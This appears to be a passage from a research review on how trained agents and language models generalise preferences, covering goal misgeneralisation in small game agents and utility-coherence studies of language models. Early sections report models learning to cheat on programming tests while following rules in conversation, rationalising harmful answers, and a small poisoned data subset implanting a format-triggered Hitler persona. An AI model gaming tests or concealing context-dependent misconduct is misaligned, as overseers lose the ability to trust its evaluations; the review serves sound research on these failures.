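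The model's behaviour changed mostly when the mathematical cue was present. Its answers to harmful requests barely changed when the requests were in plain words, set in a fictional scene, or introduced with the word "Hypothetically". It gave somewhat more harmful answers when the requests were rewritten as code, which looks a little like mathematics. The model thus extended its new behaviour to new requests far more readily than to new formats, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise which of the two rewards applied.

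Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules before this stage, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. The rules slowed the change but didn't prevent it. After 60 steps, these versions gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in mathematical form, and by 120 steps their rate roughly matched the original model's. In 92% of these cases, they wrote in their reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. One, for example, described the weapon in the request as "just a small weapon". A model can therefore cite the same rule in every context while its choices under that rule change.

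In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38% on new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, but only slightly on another set of programming tasks and on written tasks such as writing a thank-you note. For the versions with rules, the researchers then used about a quarter of each training step for questions that rewarded following the rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations. These models cheated just as much on the programming tests. They had learned to follow the rule in conversation and break it in programming, which earned them both rewards.

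The separation wasn't complete, since both kinds of training made the models somewhat more likely to take harmful actions in a separate test of agents. The models had also learned from the rules to prefer American companies and certain cheeses, and later training often weakened the preference for American companies but left the one for cheeses mostly intact. This happened even when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule, so training on one task can disturb an unrelated preference. Khursheed and colleagues studied one fairly small model and made the rewarded cues unusually clear, which probably made splitting easier than it would be in ordinary training.

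### The cues a model uses

A model may divide its situations differently from its developers, who think of a context as a kind of work. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose later training combines many datasets, each aimed at one behaviour. Because each dataset has its own style of wording and formatting, a model can learn to attach the behaviour to the style. For example, a model rejects a true statement when the question comes in a particular format. The task is the same as in other formats, but the wording matches a different part of the model's training.

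Such cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 90 of about 3,000 training examples answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, and all 90 used an unusual answer format. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the full set under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping to confine the effect to prompts with that instruction. When they later used the unusual format without the instruction, most copies of the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. When they included the instruction, the models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all their answers. But the models also did so in a substantial share of answers under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses many of the same words.

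Copies of the model that differed only in their random seeds also behaved differently. Under the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Testing a preference across several kinds of task could therefore miss that it changes with the wording of the prompt, and a result from one trained copy may not hold for another.

### What would predict a general disposition or a split

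The other tasks in the mixture seem to have the largest effect on whether a preference spreads across contexts. In the experiments of Betley and Wang, all of the fine-tuning or reward training pushed towards one kind of bad answer, and the misconduct spread. Where good examples, safety training or penalties opposed misconduct in some contexts, it survived mainly in the others. This matches the simple policy in which tasks that agree strengthen a shared preference and tasks that conflict leave separate ones.

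But Khursheed and colleagues' original model learned to cheat with nothing opposing it, and its cheating spread only a little. The persona account may explain some of the difference, since exploiting a badly written test suggests less malice than planting flaws in code. The account also fits a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reported by Dubiński and colleagues, that telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable cut the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%.

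These explanations are tentative because they come largely from comparing experiments that used different models, tasks and measures. Researchers could test them on ordinary preferences as well as misconduct. If they are right, a model trained on a mixture that rewards honesty over flattery in conversation, programming and agentic work, in many formats and in similar amounts, should carry that ranking into new kinds of work. If the mixture rewards honesty only in conversation and rewards flattery in programming, adding conversations should make the model more honest in conversation but leave it almost as flattering in programming.

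## What small trained agents choose in situations they never met

A language model's preferences might come from its rewards, from example answers or from the text it was first trained on, and these influences are hard to separate. Small agents allow a cleaner test because they start with random weights and train on one simple game, so researchers know every reward the agents received.

### The coin at the end of the level

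CoinRun, the game in Krakovna and Kramar's example, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin, dies or takes 1,000 steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this game, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They sometimes picked it up because it lay in their path. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got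 it in 55.50%. The trained agent was probably better at staying alive, which may explain the small difference.

In training, getting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right all earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall to test whether the agent was trying to reach the wall or just move right. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes the agent's choices best. This preference held in new levels, even though it wasn't the one the designers wanted.

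The agent also had a critic, which estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The policy and the critic shared the part of the network that processes images, and both were trained on the same reward. Yet the policy kept moving the agent right, past the place the critic rated highest. Training on a single reward therefore doesn't guarantee that even the parts of one agent favour the same thing.

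When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, so that moving right and getting the coin could conflict, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a version in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including the 80% where it had never seen one.

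A small share of such levels in training has a large effect given how little reward depends on them. If these levels make up 2% of training and an agent misses the coin in 40% of them, it loses 0.02 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.08 points per level on average, out of a possible 10. Training that stopped slightly short of the best policy could easily leave a loss that small uncorrected.

For this reason, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that tries to minimise an agent's largest expected regret rather than maximise its average return. Regret in a level is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could get. The paper proves that an agent can still end up with the wrong goal when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In tests on small grids, regret-based methods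 were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. The goal an agent learns can therefore depend on how training combines the levels as well as on the reward within each one.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, as though keys were still scarce, even though half of them were now useless.

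### One network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a square region at the top right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agents tended to head for that corner unless the training region had been quite large. A little variation in the goal's position during training helped less here than in CoinRun.

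Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents, whose training region was five squares by five. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In some of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

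The agent's choices were partly predictable. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed somewhat more than a third of the errors.

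The straight-line distance to the cheese affected whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. An agent with stable trade-offs could also choose differently in different mazes, for example by valuing both and going to the cheese only when the walk was short. But it would have no obvious reason to respond to straight-line distance as well, since cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The result fits shard theory's claim that the situation activates particular goals. Turner, who helped develop the theory, supervised the project.

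The researchers also found parts of the network that tracked the cheese. At one layer, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of them had high values at the cheese's position. Changing one of that layer's 32,768 numbers often made the agent go to a different part of the maze. In another test, the researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from a second maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

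The researchers could also weaken the agent's pursuit of the cheese or strengthen its pursuit of the corner by adding or subtracting patterns of activity inside the network. The two changes could be combined without interfering with each other. The two goals therefore seem to depend on partly separate processes, so they are probably distinct rather than one habit described in two ways.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later studied a related game and found a more orderly set of goals. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. When the researchers removed the locks, the order no longer mattered and the agent could go straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still find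 its way around. Most of these results come from one saved copy of a single small network.

### The same reward with different random seeds

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found a less intuitive explanation, which they report in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either.

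Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents with the same reward for reaching a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the first group had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the image's green channel, and the second group through its red channel.

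An agent's choices were still related to one another. In mazes with black backgrounds, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between a yellow gem and a red line. One unusual agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. So the random seed can change how an agent ranks these objects without making its choices inconsistent.

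Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who tested only a few agents would probably have missed this preference.

The researchers also noticed that counting choices measures preferences imperfectly, because an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. A less extreme frequency might reflect a weaker preference or accidental steps.

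### Choices among 24 objects

Brown and Young ran the most direct test of whether an agent's choices in new situations fit one ranking. Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids, with a new layout in every episode. An agent earned 1 point for reaching an object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The episode ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 steps.

The objects were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, making 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, bringing the total to 108.

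For the test, they added a fourth colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first, or neither.

They then tried to explain an agent's choices by giving each object a single score and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. Fitting this formula takes more than transitivity, because the formula also links the strengths of different preferences. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring 73% of the time, and a blue ring over a black plus 73% of the time, it should choose the red cross over the black plus 88% of the time.

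Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This excludes pairs where the two objects' shares of the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. The figure is an average over 298 agents, including 190 trained in mazes where some stages had a second object that earned no reward.

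Some of the errors are probably due to chance. If an agent had no preference between two objects, 100 choices would still produce a gap of at least 10 points more than a third of the time, and no set of scores could predict which object it would choose more often. The 89.73% figure may therefore somewhat understate how consistent the agents' underlying preferences were.

### Salient features and earlier goals

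The agents usually valued new objects for features shared with the training object, but some features mattered more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both earned reward for a red object of one shape, so the difference must come from something other than the amount of reward.

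Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. Training an agent on one feature could also raise or lower how much it valued another. Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to favour colour over shape, so shape may matter more only with these images and this type of network.

Earlier goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them.

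If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the red cross, so it had less to learn about the shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

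### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict preferences from training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten and simulates how those ten change during training.

The method treats an object's value, v, as the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is σ(v). The simulated training then raises

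J = σ(v) + τ · h(σ(v))

The first term rewards reaching the object. In the second, h measures how uncertain the outcome is, and τ controls how much weight that uncertainty gets. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, since real agents aren't.

The ten numbers form a list, w. Another list, φ, has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. A table S, which the researchers fitted to the agents' choices, records how salient the features are and how they affect one another. An object's value is then v = φ · Sw, and each step of training moves w in the direction

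∇J = (1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number that sets the size of the step. For a given object, Sᵀφ never changes, so training always moves w along the same straight line. The movement stops when 1 − τv reaches zero, at v = 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a final v of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the object.

To picture this, suppose w had only two numbers, so each possible w was a point on a sheet of paper. All the points at which a red diamond had a value of 1.43 would form a straight line, and training on the red diamond would move w to the nearest point on that line. Training on a red cross would then move w to the nearest point on a second line. Where it ended up on the second line would depend on where it started, which is how an earlier goal can affect later preferences. Mathematicians call each of these moves a projection. With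 ten numbers, flat surfaces called hyperplanes replace the lines.

Brown and Young's fitted saliences, about 9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, can illustrate how this affects preferences. For simplicity, suppose that features don't affect one another and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross has to raise the total value of red and cross to 1.43. Cross gets 9/13.5 of the increase, or 0.95, and red gets the other 0.48.

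If the agent trained on a red diamond first, red already has a value of 0.80. The red cross then needs only another 0.63, and cross receives two thirds of that, or 0.42.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

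The last two agents earned the same rewards for the same objects, but in a different order. If offered a green cross and a green diamond, the agent trained on the red diamond first would choose the diamond 55% of the time, while the agent trained on the red cross first would choose the cross 63% of the time. Each agent applies a single set of values to new objects, but the order of its training determined what those values were.

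The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents together. It predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often from the agent's training history alone, and was right for 79% of pairs that weren't near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right for 72%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order had a real but small effect overall.

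The model also worked for agents with longer histories than the agents it was fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents, its error in predicting two-stage agents was about half that of a model that gave every outcome equal probability.

### How far the consistency goes

Most of the 108 agents' choices fit one ranking, which is surprising because every training episode contained only one object. A tendency to choose erratically between two objects would therefore not have reduced their reward.

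A simple explanation is that the network processed each object separately. Brown and Young used a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image. If each object produces a response that depends on its colour and shape, and the agent moves towards the strongest response, its choices will fit a ranking even if it never compares the objects. This is compatible with the finding that one value for each colour and one for each shape described an agent's choices nearly as well as a separate value for each object. If this explanation is right, the consistency came largely from the architecture.

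The test also changed the objects but not the kind of maze, so a preference that held in these mazes might not hold in larger ones or against a different background. Brown and Young averaged each agent's choices over 100 mazes, so the results don't show whether a preference was the same in every layout. An agent that chose whichever object looked closer in some layouts and always chose red in others could still have a steady average. Averaging would therefore have made it hard to detect the dependence on context that Mini and colleagues found.

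Each agent also had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that their many related training histories partly make up for this, and those histories do make it unlikely that chance explains the broad patterns. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an individual agent could have a different ranking with another seed. The experiments used a single architecture and training algorithm, so they can't show which findings depend on those choices.

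Only the single-stage agents directly show the effect of training on one reward. The findings about persistence and order come from agents whose reward changed partway through training. Brown and Young don't report a separate consistency figure for the 12 agents that trained on one object with nothing else in the maze, but their standard error implies that accuracy varied little between agents, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Even if those 12 agents accounted for all of that variation, their average accuracy would have been at least about 74%.

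### What the three views predicted

Brown and Young found that agents chose consistently, as predicted by the view that training pushes toward general preferences. But on that view, choices become consistent because agents lose reward when their choices conflict, and agents that trained with one object at a time never lost reward this way. CoinRun supports the view better. When the coin and the end of the level were sometimes in different places, agents did lose reward by going to the wrong one, and training on a few such levels changed what they pursued in many others.

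The contextual view gave no reason to expect choices between unfamiliar objects to fit one ranking, so Brown and Young's results count against its strongest form, in which behaviour outside training is undetermined. A defender could reply that a new object in a familiar maze is hardly a new context. The cheese-seeking agent better supports the contextual view, since what it pursued depended on the layout of the maze.

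As the third view predicted, the network's biases and training history shaped the agents' preferences. Latent policy gradients turn a training history into numerical predictions, so the complaint that this view predicts nothing doesn't hold, at least for small agents. But the view is also compatible with inconsistent choices, so the agents' consistency isn't evidence for it.

A further experiment could distinguish between the views by giving several objects different rewards, such as 3 points for a red cross, 2 for a blue ring and 1 for a black plus. One group of agents would meet a single object in each episode. Another would meet two but have time to reach only one, so a poor choice would earn less reward. The researchers would train both groups with many random seeds and at least two architectures, and vary the order in which agents first met the objects.

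Researchers would then fit scores to each agent's choices in familiar mazes and use those scores to predict its choices in larger mazes with new backgrounds. They would also vary the number of steps to each object separately from its straight-line distance, to test whether the agent's trade-offs were stable.

The first view predicts that scores will transfer better for agents that had to choose in training, even for pairs of objects they had never seen together. The contextual view predicts that both groups' scores will work well in one kind of maze and poorly in the other. On the third view, how well the scores transfer should depend more on the architecture, seed and order of training than on whether the agents ever had to choose.

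## How consistent the measured choices of language models are

Researchers also fit scores to the choices of language models, though they rarely know which rewards those models received. A single ranking describes the choices well as long as every question takes the same form, but less well when the options differ only slightly, when the context changes, or when the model has to act on its preference.

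### How researchers elicit a preference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method that several later studies adopted. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two of these outcomes at a time as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with a single letter. Researchers call this a forced choice because the model can't answer that it has no preference.

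The model usually answered each prompt ten times with the two options in one order and ten times with them swapped. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome measures how strongly the model prefers it.

The options have to be shown in both orders because models sometimes pick a letter regardless of which option it labels. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked A in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model expresses indifference by picking the same letter every time. Averaging over both orders counts these cases as a 50% preference, and it markedly improved the fit of their utility model across a wide range of language models. Their interpretation is sensible for close calls, but averaging also hides one way in which choices depend on context, since an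 ordinary task presents the options in only one order.

The next step converts these percentages into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance s²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(s²(x) + s²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic curve does in the Bradley–Terry model. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, it does so 69% of the time. The extra variance parameter lets the formula describe outcomes about which a model's answers are unusually erratic.

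The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers therefore started with a random selection of pairs, then added pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. They judged the fit by how well the utilities predicted choices that were not used in the fitting.

### More orderly choices in larger models

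The study covered 18 open and 5 proprietary models, from very small ones to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all well behind the current frontier. Larger models were more decisive: they chose the same outcome more reliably when a question was repeated or its options were reordered. Mazeika and colleagues point out that decisiveness alone proves little, because a model could choose reliably within every pair and still have no overall ranking.

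They therefore drew random sets of three outcomes and looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose between each pair by coin toss, about a quarter of the sets would be circular, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns are. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

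The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities predict more than single-letter answers, but they did not predict well over a third of the open-ended ones.

Another of their results suggests that a better fit need not mean steadier preferences over time. They offered models $1,000 now or some other sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. Hyperbolic discounting, which leads an agent to abandon its own plans, closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, and it fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Exponential discounting fitted them worse. Every question compared a delayed sum with an immediate one, so the results imply that preferences would reverse but don't demonstrate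 it.

Fitted utilities also imply exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b, then calculated how many units of one good matched one unit of another. If two goods have the same a, and their values of b differ by 2.3a, ten units of the lesser good are worth one of the greater. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The researchers add that the same model may deny this preference if asked outright, so its direct answers can conflict with the trade-off that best summarises thousands of its forced choices.

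### One hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of preference. In their view, a real preference should extend to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers started from statements in *Utility Engineering* that describe something whose quality can vary. For each statement, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven. The instructions gave the example of an electricity generator, which could range from poor to excellent. GPT-5.5 then ranked the versions in each ladder, and the researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders, all of which it had ranked exactly as intended.

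A further check tested whether each step changed only the intended quality. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright, and the result was inconclusive for 115, most of which stayed in the experiment. This is a limited problem because a model that prefers the fifth version to the fourth for any reason must, to be consistent, rate the fifth at least as highly as the fourth against other statements. When shown two versions from the same ladder, models chose the intended one 97.3% of the time on average.

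The main test compared each of a ladder's seven versions with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. Each pair was tested 20 times, ten in each order, with the usual randomness in the models' answers turned off. That gives 4,200 answers per ladder and 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven versions beat one outside statement. A curve passes if no version wins less often than the version below it. This test compares answers to seven related questions, whereas error-incoherence compares repeated answers to one question.

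Four invented curves show how the test works. The last column gives the share of the variation that the closest non-decreasing curve explains.

| Wins out of 20, from worst version to best | Result | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15, 18 | Pass | 100% |
| 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15, 18 | Fail | 99.7% |
| 0, 0, 0, 20, 0, 20, 20 | Fail | 71% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Pass | No variation |

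The second curve rises almost as steadily as the first but fails because of a single win. The third contains a complete reversal, yet it counts as the same kind of failure. A curve passes only if all six of its steps hold. If each step held independently 95% of the time, only 74% of curves would pass.

The pass rates for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning were:

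| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, and the smallest gained the most. In other models it made little difference or, with GLM-4.5, lowered the score, so the evidence for the general claim that reasoning reduces incoherence comes mostly from one family. Model size did not reliably predict the score. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 Standard both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard scored with it.

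Some of the passes come from flat curves. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest figure of any model. At least 22% of its curves must have passed without such a trend. A flat curve can be consistent, since even a poor generator may be better than an earthquake, but it gives the model few chances to fail. Reasoning also made reliable trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their improvement may have come from flatter curves.

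Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least consistent on subjects where people disagree. When models answered without reasoning, the average pass rate was 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species. The explanation is plausible, but the categories are small. Personal freedom had three ladders, life and species had four, and religion, another weak category, had one.

### How both results can be true

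The two studies test different parts of a ranking. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart, like the kayak, the fall in poverty and the asteroid, so a model can rank them correctly with only a rough sense of which is better. The ladders compare versions that are next to each other in the ranking. A dip in a curve is a circular preference only if it crosses 50%. The model then prefers the better version to the worse one when it sees both, the worse one to an outside statement, and the outside statement to the better version.

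A fitted utility function can also be accurate overall and still make errors on many ladders. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four groups of outcomes, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. If errors occurred at random at that rate, all seven choices on a ladder would match the predictions about 67% of the time (0.944⁷), which is close to many of the pass rates in the ladder study. The calculation is rough, because close choices produce more errors than distant ones and some errors leave a curve intact.

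Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. Given one trial that a ladder statement won and one that it lost, their fitted formula gave the win a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the versions, the figure was 66.4%. The models clearly responded to quality, usually in the right direction.

The studies support a rough ranking of outcomes, though the order of closely ranked ones is unreliable. The fitted utilities are a reliable guide to whether a model would rather see poverty fall or receive a kayak, but they are less reliable for predicting how much better an outcome must be before the model changes its choice.

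### Changes in wording and situation

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the form of the question changed the utilities. They translated the question into six other languages, rephrased it, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the question inside long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is reassuring for those two models, but none of the changes gave them a different reason to choose one option over another.

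In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), researchers varied the circumstances of a purchase. Every model chose the premium option more often when the cues suggested pleasure than when they suggested usefulness, on average more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one increased premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account increased them by 36%. If the rate started at 10%, these increases would raise it to about 35% and 14%, respectively.

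A treat and a routine purchase could reasonably count as different outcomes even when the product is the same, in which case the choices don't conflict. The gift card is harder to explain this way because the buyer gives up the same value for the same product. It had the smallest measured effect, but it is the clearest case of a choice that changes with its framing. Human buyers show similar effects, so the models may have learned this pattern from people.

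Checks on wording can also miss cues that nobody thought to vary, as with the models that misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data.

### From stated preferences to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing their answers about general principles with their choices in detailed scenarios. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and then whether it would divert a runaway trolley.

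The gap between models' stated values and their choices in scenarios depends partly on which answers researchers allow. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models give a neutral answer to the general question removes weak preferences and brings the rest much closer to their forced choices in scenarios. When models can stay neutral in the scenarios, however, many keep answering that it depends, and the correlation between the two rankings falls to around zero or below. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model declined to choose, rather than that it chose against its stated values.

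Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a decision about an imaginary trolley is still only a statement. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and required them to start on the chosen one. In one experiment, the tasks were questions from Quora. The researchers added questions designed to draw out the kind of writing models produce when free to write anything, and nearly every model preferred these to the Quora questions. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. In another experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, and they picked the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative.

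More capable models had circular preferences less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of circular preferences on the Quora questions. This supports Mazeika and colleagues, but part of the trend comes from weak models that tend to choose an option because of where it is listed. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could be due to chance. On professional work tasks, the correlation without such models was −0.25, which could also be due to chance. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the figures that include these models, because a model that chooses by position is inconsistent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat choosing by position as indifference, so the two studies partly disagree about what counts as inconsistency.

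Choosing a task and then starting it is still a fairly small commitment, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder when good work would bring about an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, that outcome ranked high in the model's own fitted utilities, and in the other it ranked low. Three language models then judged which piece was better without seeing the incentive.

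The models' utilities predicted 94.4% of their choices, but the pieces they wrote for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for those pieces.

The models could do better work, and the judges could detect the improvement. When the researchers added an appeal for effort, the pieces won 76.8% of the time, with reliable gains in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling the model that it was world-class at the task, instead of skilled, gave a win rate of 61.2%. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the pieces won only 40.5% of the time against pieces from a competition with no sponsor, so the consequences described in the prompt did affect the models' work.

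This is the strongest evidence that an orderly ranking in one context need not carry over to another. Someone who prefers an outcome and believes that effort will help achieve it has a reason to try harder. But the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and their reaction to harmful causes could come from training to avoid harm rather than from thinking about the prize. Many of the outcomes were also about which nationality or religion would benefit, and a model could slightly prefer one in a forced choice yet treat that preference as irrelevant to the quality of a translation. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

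*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether preferences fitted to models' answers to forced-choice questions predict what the same models do in the last round of several economic games. Models have no reason to plan ahead in the last round, so a mismatch between predicted and observed results can't come from a wrong guess about how far ahead they look. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff. For the other player's payoff and for effects on the environment, its size and importance depended on the game and the model.

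### What reward training contributed

None of these results shows whether reward training made the choices more or less consistent. Nearly all the models had gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and reward training, and any of these stages could have produced the rough ranking or the errors in its fine order. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues suggest that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in training objectives, but acknowledge that they had no pretrained models to compare.

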